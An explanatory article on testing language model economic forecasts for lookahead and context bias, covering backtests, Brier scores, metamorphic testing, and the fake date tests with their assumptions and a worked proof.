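# Prompt sensitivity tests as a check on evaluations of language model forecasts

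## Why is it hard to test a language model's forecasts on past events?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a vast collection of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. People ask these programs about the future, such as what inflation will be next year, who will win an election, or whether a central bank will cut its interest rate. Economists are particularly interested because a forecast from a language model costs far less than a survey of experts. Anyone who wants to rely on these forecasts needs some measure of how accurate they are.

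The most reliable way to test a model's forecasts is to ask about events that have not happened yet, wait, and compare the answers with the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard, but it can take months or years. Researchers therefore usually run a backtest, in which they ask the model to forecast past events whose outcomes the researchers already know, and score the answers at once.

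### How a backtest works with an ordinary model

Economists usually test a forecasting model on past data by basing each forecast only on figures from earlier periods, as Eliseev and Seleznev explain in *Fake Date Tests* (2026). For example, an economist might have a statistical model that predicts next quarter's inflation from recent inflation, growth and interest rates, and want to know how it would have performed from 2005 to 2024. She fits the model to data up to the end of 2004 and forecasts the first quarter of 2005. Then she adds that quarter's figures, fits the model again and forecasts the second quarter. She repeats this through the end of 2024, which gives her eighty forecasts to compare with the actual inflation figures.

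Forecasts for a period that the training data cover are in-sample, and forecasts for later periods are out-of-sample. The economist moves the date forward step by step so that every forecast is out-of-sample for the model that produced it, even though she knows how things turned out. But statistical agencies revise their figures, and a model that runs on revised figures has better information than any forecaster had at the time. In *ChatMacro*, an evaluation of ChatGPT's inflation forecasts, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) treat accounting for these revisions as crucial to a reliable test.

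### Why it breaks down with a language model

The procedure depends on refitting the model at every date. This takes moments for a small statistical model but is prohibitively expensive for a leading language model, so the developer trains the model once and then leaves the weights fixed. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in mid-2025 has trained on newspapers from 2008 and on seventeen years of writing about how the events in them turned out.

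*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the example of Kodak. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares were at one point up about 318%. Later models were almost certainly trained on news of both the loan and the jump, and learned the two together. If a researcher now shows such a model the original headline and asks whether the shares will rise, the model may answer correctly from memory, without any judgement about corporate loans.

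Some researchers keep later text out of language models by training them only on text from before a cutoff date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models from scratch, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion weights. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes a series with monthly cutoffs over the same years and up to 4 billion weights. But Eliseev and Seleznev judged the dated models they knew of to be several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones, and a researcher can learn little about how a leading model of today will forecast from the score of a small model with a 2013 cutoff.

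The remaining option is to keep the large model and ask it only about events after its cutoff. The first problem is that the published cutoff date may be unreliable. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, it gave the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2023, but Alam and colleagues found that its documentation later gave December 2023. Developers publish these dates to warn users about outdated answers, and Paleka and colleagues regard them as a guideline at best. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the right date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November, once the prompt said its knowledge ran to November. Paleka and colleagues concede that the model may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit. The release date is a safer cutoff, because a model whose weights are fixed at release cannot contain information from after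 that date.

Testing a model only on events after its release date leaves very few forecasts to score. For a model released a year ago, there are only four new quarterly figures for economic growth. Eliseev and Seleznev used eighty quarterly dates in their experiments, from May 2005 to February 2025. Collecting eighty new ones would take twenty years, and nobody would still be using the model by then. They rarely saw a model more than two months old in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of language models.

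### The cutoff instruction

The usual workaround is a cutoff instruction, a sentence in the prompt that tells the model not to use knowledge from after a stated date. In an early example, *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024) told Google's PaLM model to assume that it was, say, 15 February 2020 and asked for its best forecast of American inflation over the coming quarters. They added, "Do not use any information that was not available to you as of" that date. This gave them four years of forecasts without waiting for new data. PaLM's errors were smaller than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel of economists, in most years and at almost all horizons.

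Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici acknowledged that this result is meaningful only if the answer PaLM gave in retrospect resembles the one it would have given in real time. As a check, they asked it to pretend that the date was 1 January 2020 and say whether Queen Elizabeth II was alive. It answered that she was alive and 93 years old. This is mildly reassuring, but a royal death is a very prominent event, and Alam and colleagues point out that a model may find such events much easier to recognise and leave out than an ordinary economic statistic. Later studies found that knowledge from after the stated date gets into forecasts despite the instruction.

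### Lookahead bias and context bias

Lookahead bias is the distortion of measured accuracy that arises when a model uses knowledge from after the date at which it is supposed to be forecasting. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define it precisely. They write an outcome as

Y = μ + ε

where μ is the best forecast that anyone could make from the input and the information available at the time, and ε is the remainder, which nobody could have foreseen. A forecast that uses only the permitted information cannot be correlated with ε. If a model's forecasts are, information has reached them from the future.

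Eliseev and Seleznev gave Qwen3 Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the date 15 August 2008 and a few statistics current at the time, and asked it to forecast inflation for July 2009. The model predicted a substantial decline, and its explanation referred to the sharp drop in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Oil had peaked only in July 2008, and neither futures prices nor analysts' reports in mid-August made the later collapse obvious. Such explicit references to later events are uncommon. This knowledge can also change a forecast without appearing in the explanation, so reading the explanations is a poor way to rule out its influence.

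Context bias distorts measured accuracy because the model knows more about the circumstances of a past date than it will know about the present when somebody uses it. Suppose a researcher asks for a forecast from November 2008 and puts three statistics in the prompt. The model can also use whatever its training data contain about that autumn, such as the bank failures, the speeches of central bankers, and the arguments over how far governments should step in. Using this information is legitimate because it was all public in November 2008. If the researcher uses the same model next year, again with three statistics, it will lack comparable knowledge of that year's policy debates, and its forecasts may well be worse.

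Context bias can remain even when no future knowledge leaks. A cutoff instruction that worked perfectly would remove all knowledge of what happened after November 2008 but leave the model with as much information about November 2008 as before.

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured a closely related effect they call recency, meaning legitimate knowledge that changes with distance from the training cutoff. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known at least thirty days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Relative to human forecasters on the same questions, four of the five still did better on the older questions than on the newer ones. This decline occurs after the cutoff, whereas context bias concerns the difference between periods inside the training data and periods after them,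 but both would have the same cause. Supplying recent news only partly helps. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tracked models' answers to questions drawn from daily news between 2020 and 2024 and found that accuracy fell over time, even when the models received up-to-date articles.

### Forecast distributions and the Brier score

A language model can answer the same prompt with a forecast of 2.5% on one occasion and 3% on the next. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and it picks less likely ones more often as the temperature rises. Researchers therefore send the prompt many times and record the spread of answers, called the forecast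 distribution. Eliseev and Seleznev drew 100 answers for each prompt at a temperature of 0.7.

The spread of a model's answers can contain information that an average would hide. Alam and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4 Turbo to forecast American inflation twelve months ahead, using prompts that set the date in May 2021. The model answered 8.6% in 17.5% of its responses. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53%.

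The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

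Because the score squares the forecast's error, it is very sensitive to small amounts of leaked knowledge. Suppose a model would have given an event a 60% chance without knowing the outcome, and the event happened. That forecast scores 0.16. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the score drops by three quarters, to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie derive the general form of this relation.

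### When a score supports a conclusion

An evaluation is valid if its score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. In forecasting, that conclusion is about how accurate the model will be on future events, or whether it will do better than a rival. A researcher can compute a Brier score correctly and still have an invalid evaluation, because the score measures performance under conditions that will not recur.

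Alam and colleagues observed the gap directly. They compared GPT-4 Turbo's estimates of the current month's inflation with those that the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland publishes, using the mean squared error, which applies the same squaring to numerical forecasts. For months up to April 2023, which they took as the training cutoff, the model's error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's. For the next twelve months, also tested in retrospect, it was 12.8 times as large. From May 2024 to June 2025 they asked the model live, every hour, and the ratio was 7.3. The ratio is a fairer guide than the raw error, which fell in the live period because inflation had calmed down. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones may forecast far better, but the backtest on the early months would have misled anyone who used it to predict accuracy in the later ones. The figures also don't separate the two biases,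 since knowledge of outcomes and knowledge of circumstances both run out around the training cutoff.

If one model recalls more of the past than another, a backtest may also rank it higher for that reason alone. Removing both biases would not make every backtest valid, because the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a researcher in 2025 who reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that can tell it is being graded in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no.

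Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone, however many a researcher collects, cannot separate skill from recency and leaked outcomes in a backtest score. Researchers need another source of evidence, and a prompt sensitivity test is an easy way to get it. The researcher changes a part of the prompt that should not affect the forecast, samples the model again, and checks whether the forecast distribution stays the same. For instance, Eliseev and Seleznev's fake date tests change the date to 2030 but keep the economic statistics the same.

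## How can a test find a fault when the right forecast is unknown?

In a backtest, the researcher knows the outcome but not the right forecast. For example, she can look up American inflation in July 2009, but not what a given model would have predicted in August 2008 without any later knowledge. She would need that prediction to tell good judgement from memory. A prompt sensitivity test avoids the problem by comparing the model's forecasts with each other. Software engineers worked out the logic of such comparisons long before language models existed.

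### Checking outputs against each other

Testers usually run a program on some input and compare the output with the correct one. The source of the correct answer is called a test oracle, and many programs have no practical oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily check that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the two ends and run the program again. If it returns 34 in one direction and 31 in the other, the tester knows it contains a fault without knowing the true distance.

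Testers call a property like this a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the program, x₁ to xₙ are two or more inputs, and f(x₁) to f(xₙ) are their outputs. If the relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs, the relation Rₒ must hold between the outputs. In the route example, Rᵢ is "the same network with the ends swapped" and Rₒ is "the same distance".

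This kind of test can reveal a fault even when the original output is correct. Chen and colleagues describe a program for solving systems of linear equations that contains a small programming error. For one system of three equations, it returns the right solution, (0, 0, ⅓), so substituting these numbers back into the equations reveals no error. Swapping the second and third equations cannot change the solution, but after the swap the program reports that there is none. A fault can likewise go unnoticed in a backtest when the forecast is accurate.

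The method suits language models because many of their tasks have several acceptable answers, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) give a simple example in *LLMORPH*. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. The model answered "unknown", which is right because the sentence is about where glaciers form, not what they produce. When the researchers added random spaces to the text, it answered "cirque". A program can detect this fault by checking whether the two answers differ.

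Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition of correct behaviour, so violating it reveals a fault, but satisfying it doesn't prove that a program is correct. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) explains that because sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), a tester can compare a program's values for sin(12) and sin(π − 12) without knowing the correct value of either. A program that returned zero for every input would pass this check despite being wrong.

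### Equality, direction and the rules of probability

The outputs can be related in ways other than equality. Segura and colleagues mention a test of search engines in which the tester adds a word to a query and checks that the number of results does not go up. In their example, Google reported about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing". Three kinds of relation are useful for forecasts.

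In some tests the outputs must be equal. A researcher might list the current interest rate before the inflation figure in one prompt and after it in another, and expect the same forecast from both. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) call this an invariance test in *Beyond Accuracy*. They applied such tests to commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Changing the place names in tweets about airlines should have made no difference, but Google's program failed 20.8% of these tests.

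In other tests, the output must move in a known direction. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate next month. The researcher adds a statement in which the bank's governor argues for a cut, and checks that the probability rises. She doesn't need to know how far it should rise. Ribeiro and colleagues call this a directional expectation test. When they added negative phrases such as "You are lame." to the tweets, Google's program rated the text as noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. Neither kind of test needs labeled answers, so a researcher can run both on as much text as she likes.

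A third kind of test uses the rules of probability to link forecasts on different questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) list ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, at least one forecast is wrong, because at most one party can win. Someone who sold a one-dollar bet on each party at those prices would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. A rate cut by June cannot be more likely than a rate cut by December. If the chance of a recession is 30%, and the chance of a rate cut given a recession is 80%, the chance of both must be 24%. Paleka and colleagues allow for some noise, since a model that forecasts 48% on one run and 50% on the next is not badly flawed. Their threshold for a violation is an inconsistency as large as giving the two parties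 110% in total.

The fake date tests expect the forecast to stay the same when the prompt changes. This makes their results easy to interpret, but the tests rely heavily on the claim that the change should not matter.

### What makes a change irrelevant?

That claim can be wrong. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three language models and found that the outputs violated the expected relation in 18% of them on average. They examined 937 violations by hand, and only about 60% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, mostly because relations between pieces of ordinary language have exceptions. In *LLMORPH*, they report that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

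Whether changing the input should change the output depends on the task. Ribeiro and colleagues expected no change when they replaced Cuba with Canada in a tweet, because the task was to judge the writer's mood. In another task, the program had to decide whether two questions were duplicates. Replacing England with Turkey in one of two questions about England's population should change the answer, because the questions are then about different countries. Even swapping the ends of a route can matter if there are one-way streets.

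Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, turn this idea into a measurement. They distinguish the purpose of a prompt, which is what the user wants to know, from its articulation, which is how the user happens to put it. A good model should give the same distribution of answers to two articulations of one purpose, and different distributions for different purposes. To see how far a model does this, they split the variance of its answers (the average squared distance from the overall mean) into three parts:

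total variance = variance between purposes + variance between wordings of the same purpose + variance between repeated answers to the same prompt

Dividing each part by the total gives three shares that add up to one. Suppose a researcher asks for inflation forecasts in two situations, with current inflation at 2% and at 6%, and words each request in two ways. When inflation is 2%, the model's answers average 2.0% under one wording and 2.4% under the other. When it is 6%, they average 4.8% and 5.2%. The two situations therefore average 2.2% and 5.0%, each 1.4 points from the overall mean, so the variance between purposes is 1.4² = 1.96. Each wording is 0.2 points from the mean for its situation, which adds 0.2² = 0.04. If repeated answers to one prompt have a variance of 0.25, the total is 2.25. Purpose accounts for 87% of it, wording for 2% and repetition for 11%.

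Kunievsky and Evans asked five models how many ten-foot trucks someone should rent to move 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes. They used fifty wordings and collected fifty answers for each combination of wording and number. For a version of Meta's Llama model with 70 billion weights, the number of boxes accounted for 80.5% of the variance in the answers and the wording for 2.3%. For a version with 8 billion weights, the wording accounted for 4.8%, but the number of boxes accounted for only 2.4%. The rest was variation between repeated answers. A test that measured only the effect of rewording would have found little wrong with the smaller model, although its answers hardly depended on the number of boxes. The share of variance due to the number of boxes depends on how far apart the researcher sets the numbers, but going from 150 boxes to 1,000 ought to change the answer a lot.

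A model that predicts 2% inflation whatever the prompt contains will pass every test that requires two prompts to produce equal forecasts, so a researcher should also check that its forecasts change when the statistics in the prompt change. Even a model that responds properly to the prompt's purpose and ignores its wording may be inaccurate. For example, Kunievsky and Evans describe a model trained only on economic data from 2020, which could give consistent but outdated answers to questions about 2023.

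### From a greeting to a date

Adding "Good morning" or extra spaces to a prompt changes only how it is written, so the forecast should clearly stay the same. If the forecasts change systematically, the model is responding to something that has no bearing on the question.

A paraphrase is meant to change only a question's wording, but researchers have to check that it does. "Inflation in 2027" could mean the average over the year or the rise from one December to the next, and rewording the question may make one reading more likely. Kunievsky and Evans say that even people find it hard to write several prompts with exactly the same intent. They translated each question through two other languages and back into English, then had another language model discard any version whose meaning had changed. This method still relies on that model's judgement of whether the meaning is the same.

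Changing a company's name usually changes the purpose of the test. If a researcher replaces Kodak with an invented company in a headline about a government loan, the model no longer knows that the company was an old and much-reduced maker of photographic film. A human analyst in 2020 would have used that knowledge, and might well have made a different forecast without it. The name is irrelevant only if the researcher has decided that the forecast should rest on the headline alone. She can decide that, but she then has to interpret any change in the forecasts as a departure from her rule, which does not by itself prove that the model remembered what happened to the shares.

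Changing the date needs the most justification as a test, because asking for the interest rate in 2006 and asking for it in 2031 are ordinarily different questions. But prompts with different content can call for the same distribution of answers. Kunievsky and Evans compare asking whether a fair coin will land heads with asking whether a number drawn from between −1 and 1 is positive. Both should produce "yes" about half the time. To make two dates comparable in this way, a researcher has to give the model the same statistics for both and tell it not to use knowledge of either period. If the model follows that instruction, it has the same information about the economy in both cases, apart from the date itself.

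The date can still affect a forecast for legitimate reasons. Forecasts may depend on the season, and Eliseev and Seleznev note that a researcher can handle this by changing only the year. The age of the permitted knowledge is harder to handle. A careful forecaster whose information stops in 2002 might trust it less in 2030 than in 2005, and might reasonably give a wider range of answers for the later date. The test result therefore depends on the assumption that such effects are absent or small.

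### The general form of the test

Eliseev and Seleznev give one formula that covers any test of this kind. They treat a forecasting prompt as a combination of six parts: the date on which the model makes the forecast, the date it is forecasting, the cutoff date in the instruction, the variable, the information about the economy, and the text that joins these together. A researcher writes several prompts that differ in one or more of these parts, and samples many forecasts from each. If the assumptions behind the test hold, then

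h(s(F₁), s(F₂), …, s(F_K)) → 0 as N → ∞

K is the number of prompts, and N is the number of forecasts that the researcher samples from each. F₁ is the set of N forecasts from the first prompt, and so on up to F_K. The function s summarises each set, for example by its mean. The function h compares the summaries and equals zero when they are the same. The arrow means that h approaches zero as N grows.

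The choice of s determines which differences the test can find. Suppose one prompt always produces a forecast of 3%, while another produces 2% half the time and 4% the other half. If s is the mean, both summaries are 3% and h is zero, even though the forecasts differ. A researcher can instead let s be the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of forecasts at or below each value, and let h be the largest gap between the two curves, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Just below 3%, the curve for the constant forecast is at zero and the other is at one half, so h is 0.5.

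The formula refers to a limit because h will rarely be exactly zero, since two samples of a hundred answers to the same prompt will differ a little by chance. The researcher has to ask whether the gap is larger than chance alone would produce. *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* uses a statistical form of metamorphic testing to handle the same problem in image-recognition networks, whose training starts from random numbers.

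### What a match or a mismatch proves

Eliseev and Seleznev divide the assumptions behind a test into two sets. The tested assumptions, H, are those the researcher wants to check, for example that the model obeys the cutoff instruction. The maintained assumptions, A, are those she takes for granted so that the result will bear on H, for example that an obedient model ignores the date. The test relies on the implication that if all the assumptions in H and A are true, the forecast distributions match.

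In an invented example, a researcher sends a model two prompts that differ only in a label, "red" or "blue". The forecasts for blue average 3%. Those for red average 3% + a + b, where a is the effect of forbidden knowledge that the model associates with red, and b is the effect of the word "red" itself. The tested assumption is that a = 0, and the maintained assumption is that b = 0. If s is the mean and h is the absolute difference, a very large sample will give h = |a + b|.

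| Effect of forbidden knowledge (a) | Effect of the label itself (b) | Mean forecast for red | Mean forecast for blue | Gap (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 2% | 3% | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 2% | 3% | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 3% | 3% | 0 |

A gap of one point means that at least one of the two assumptions is false. It cannot show which, because forbidden knowledge and a simple reaction to the word "red" produce the same forecasts. Both effects may also be present and cancel out, so a gap of zero does not prove either assumption.

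The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. A failed prediction shows that there is an error somewhere, "but where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the point with two planets. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. It did not exist, and the discrepancy remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory. *Underdetermination in Economics* discusses the same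 difficulty for economic theories, which economists can test only together with their simplifying assumptions.

A mismatch can still be strong evidence against the tested assumption if the researcher has good grounds for the maintained one. Suppose that before the test she gives the tested assumption a 50% chance of being true and the maintained assumption a 90% chance, and treats the two as independent. Suppose too that the distributions always match if both assumptions are true, and differ 80% of the time if at least one is false. A mismatch then raises the probability that the tested assumption is false from 50% to 91%. If she had given the maintained assumption only a 50% chance, that probability would rise to 67%. With the original figures, a match would raise the probability that the tested assumption is true from 50% to 82%, which is useful evidence but far from proof. Separate evidence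 about the maintained assumptions is therefore worth seeking, as the astronomers did when they pointed their telescopes at the place where Neptune should be.

The researcher also chooses which assumptions to maintain. If she has little evidence for one of them, she can move it into the tested set. A mismatch then supports only the weaker conclusion that at least one of the tested assumptions is false, but she no longer has to take the doubtful one for granted. She can also move an assumption from the tested set to the maintained set once another test has given her some reason to accept it. Eliseev and Seleznev run two fake date tests in sequence so that they can use the result of the first to decide which assumptions to maintain in the second.

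## How do the fake date tests work?

Eliseev and Seleznev of the Bank of Russia designed two fake date tests for backtests of economic forecasts. In each test, a researcher sends a model the same economic statistics in two prompts. The real-date prompt gives the statistics their true date, and the fake-date prompt gives them a date several years after the model's release. The model may have trained on text about what happened after the true date, but no record exists of what happened after the fake one. If the model forecasts only from the statistics and knowledge from before the true date, the two prompts should produce the same forecast distribution.

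### One set of statistics under two dates

The main example uses American figures from May 2005. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had set its interest rate at 3.0%. The economy had grown by 3.6% over the year to the first quarter, and inflation was 3.5% in April. Both prompts give these figures and ask for the interest rate a year later. In test I, the six parts of the prompts are as follows.

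| Part of the prompt | Real-date prompt | Fake-date prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Current date | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| Target date | 15 May 2006 | 15 February 2031 |
| Cutoff date | 15 May 2002 | 15 May 2002 |
| Variable | Lower bound of the Fed's interest rate | Lower bound of the Fed's interest rate |
| Economic statistics | Interest rate 3.0%; growth 3.6% in the first quarter of 2005; inflation 3.5% in April 2005 | Interest rate 3.0%; growth 3.6% in the fourth quarter of 2029; inflation 3.5% in January 2030 |
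| Linking text | Instructions and answer format | The same |

The linking text begins with the cutoff instruction, which forbids any knowledge of the world from after the cutoff date, "including any historical precedents and information about economy". It makes an exception for the statistics in the prompt, which are three years newer than the cutoff. Eliseev and Seleznev tried a softer instruction in preliminary experiments, and some fake-date answers mentioned precedents from after the cutoff. The rest of the text asks the model to explain its forecast and then give a number on a new line in a fixed format, and the tests compare only these numbers.

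The periods given for the statistics move with the current date, so in both prompts the growth figure is for the latest complete quarter and the inflation figure is for the previous month. If the fake-date prompt still labelled the figures 2005, the model would have to forecast 2031 from data 25 years old, which is a much harder task. The current date is always the fifteenth of the middle month of a quarter, because the agencies have usually published both figures by about then. The researchers used the figures as first published, so later revisions could not give the model an advantage.

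Both prompts contain the phrase "lower bound", which nobody writing in 2005 would have used for the Fed's target rate. The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations*, a table of past rate decisions, lists a single target rate until December 2008, when the Fed adopted a range of 0 to 0.25%. For May 2005, the "lower bound" can only mean the target itself. The real-date prompt therefore includes a little hindsight.

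Kimi-K2 Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, forecast 5.0% when given the real-date prompt. Its explanation referred only to older events, such as the Fed's rate rises of 1994 and 1999, and assumed a quarter-point rise at each of eight meetings. The Fed did make eight quarter-point rises between June 2005 and 10 May 2006, reaching 5.00% five days before the target date.

The model may have reasoned well from three statistics, or it may have remembered the outcome and then given a plausible justification. We can't tell which from a single answer. If a hundred answers to the fake-date prompt also clustered around 5%, the statistics would be enough to explain the forecast. If they clustered around 4%, something about the date May 2005 would be raising the original forecast.

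### Why test I puts the cutoff three years back

In an ordinary backtest, the cutoff date is the same as the current date, so the prompt would tell the model to use nothing from after 15 May 2005. Test I moves the cutoff back to May 2002 to remove the effect of recent context and leave only the effect of forbidden knowledge.

The Federal Reserve table shows how much recent context can matter. The rate stood at 1.00% until the end of June 2004. The Fed then raised it eight times in a row, the eighth time on 3 May 2005. Anyone forecasting in mid-May would have known this and would probably have expected further rises. Someone given only the three statistics in the prompt could not tell whether the 3% rate was rising or falling.

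If the cutoff were May 2005, a model that followed the instruction could use the recent rises when the current date was May 2005, but it would have no basis for assuming that similar rises had preceded February 2030. Its forecasts under the two dates could therefore differ even if it followed the instruction. A cutoff of May 2002 excludes knowledge of the rises under both dates.

Eliseev and Seleznev chose three years because it is the standard medium-term horizon in macroeconomic forecasting. They argue that forecasts should become almost independent of their starting conditions over that period. The model may still use information about the spring of 2002, but this should help little in predicting the spring of 2006. They set the fake date in 2030 for a similar reason. The models they tested came out in 2025, and if the fake date were only a few months after release, a model could still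 rely on fairly recent events in its training data.

The early cutoff makes test I stricter than a backtest. A model that uses its knowledge of the 2004 rate rises breaks the instruction in test I, but a backtest dated May 2005 would allow that knowledge. A model can therefore fail test I without having lookahead bias, and Eliseev and Seleznev call test I a proxy test.

A researcher repeats the comparison for every date in the backtest. Eliseev and Seleznev used eighty dates, three variables (the interest rate, inflation and growth) and 100 answers to each of the two prompts, so one test of one model required 48,000 forecasts.

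### The assumptions A1 and A2

Test I relies on two assumptions. A1 is that the forecast uses only the statistics in the prompt and knowledge available by the cutoff date. A2 is that the current date itself doesn't affect such a forecast, provided that date is far enough from the cutoff.

To state them formally, let S be the statistics, c the cutoff date and t the current date. I(c) is the information in the model's training data that was already available at c, and ε stands for the random draws that make one answer differ from the next. A1 means that the forecast has the form

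forecast = g(t, S, I(c), ε)

where g is the model's way of turning this information into a number. The current date t appears in the formula because A1 leaves the model free to use the same information differently on different dates. A2 removes that freedom for dates that are at least d after the cutoff, where d is three years in the example:

if t₁ ≥ c + d and t₂ ≥ c + d, then g(t₁, S, I(c), ε) and g(t₂, S, I(c), ε) have the same distribution

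Eliseev and Seleznev state A1 in terms of measure theory. For given random draws, the forecast must be measurable with respect to the σ-algebra generated by S and I(c), which in practice means that S and I(c) determine it. For example, two worlds could have the same history until May 2002 and the same three statistics in May 2005, but in one the Fed raises its rate to 5% by May 2006, and in the other it cuts the rate to 2%. A developer in each world trains a model on everything people there have written. If A1 holds, both models give the same forecast for the same random draws. If the model from the first world forecasts a higher rate, knowledge from after the cutoff has affected its forecast. Nobody can run this experiment, so the researcher compares two dates instead.

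A1 requires the model to be willing to follow instructions and to know which of its knowledge comes from before the cutoff. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested how well models handle time constraints on historical facts they already knew. The results were a bad sign for cutoff instructions, since keeping later knowledge out of a forecast is probably harder than the tasks it tested.

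A2 is also a substantial assumption. Many models receive the current date automatically, in hidden text before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date, on tasks whose answers do not depend on it, and a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Most of these changes cancelled out, and overall accuracy typically moved by only about two percentage points. A whole forecast distribution may therefore shift less than the individual answers do.

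The idea behind A2 is that the model should take general economic principles from its older knowledge, such as that central banks tend to raise rates when inflation is high, but should not use that knowledge to work out what was going on at the current date. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that a model could also satisfy A2 if several effects of the date happened to cancel, and that exact equality is unrealistic. They could have required the forecasts only to stay within some small distance of each other, but choosing that distance raises other difficulties.

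### The proof of Proposition 1

Proposition 1 is that the real-date and fake-date forecasts in test I have the same distribution if A1 and A2 both hold. Let t₁ be the real date and t₂ the fake date. Both prompts have the cutoff c = t₁ − d. The proof has five steps.

1. By A1, the real-date forecast uses only the statistics and the information available at the cutoff, so it equals g(t₁, S, I(c), ε).
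2. The fake-date prompt has the same statistics and the same cutoff, so by A1 its forecast equals g(t₂, S, I(c), ε).
3. The two forecasts therefore differ only in the current date and in the target date, which is always one year later.
4. The real date is exactly d after the cutoff, because t₁ = c + d. The fake date is later than the real date, so t₂ > c + d.
5. Both dates meet the condition in A2, so the two distributions are the same.

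In the example, May 2005 is exactly three years after the cutoff of May 2002, and February 2030 is almost 28 years after it.

The published proof misprints the condition for the fake date. As printed, the condition requires the real date to be at least d after the fake date, so May 2005 would have to come at least three years after February 2030. The fake date should instead be at least d after the cutoff. The last line of the proof uses the correct condition, so the result still holds.

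The proof applies A1 to both prompts, although a backtest uses only real-date forecasts. A model that followed the instruction for May 2005 but ignored it for February 2030 would violate A1 and could fail the test. The proof also treats the statistics in the two prompts as identical, but the prompts label them with different periods. S must therefore mean the figures without their period labels, and A2 must cover the change of labels as well as the change of date.

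Eliseev and Seleznev test A1 and assume that A2 holds, so they interpret a mismatch as a failure to follow the cutoff instruction.

### Why test II moves the cutoff to the real date

Test II is the same as test I except that d is zero. In the example, the cutoff becomes 15 May 2005 in both prompts. The real-date prompt is now the one a researcher would use in an ordinary backtest.

A2 needs a gap between the cutoff and the current date, so test II replaces it with A2′, which has no gap:

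if t₁ ≥ c and t₂ ≥ c, then g(t₁, S, I(c), ε) and g(t₂, S, I(c), ε) have the same distribution

A2′ is a stronger assumption than A2 because it covers every pair of dates that A2 covers, plus dates close to the cutoff. An obedient model may now use information from its training data about the spring of 2005, including the eight rate rises. A2′ holds only if this information affects the forecasts from May 2005 and February 2030 equally.

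A sensible forecaster would violate A2′, because she would give the recent rises a lot of weight in May 2005 and almost none 25 years later. A violation is a sign of context bias in the backtest, which test II is meant to detect, but not necessarily of a defect in the model.

The proof for test II follows the same five steps with d set to zero. The real date is now the cutoff and the fake date is later, so both meet the condition in A2′. If A1 and A2′ hold, the distributions must match.

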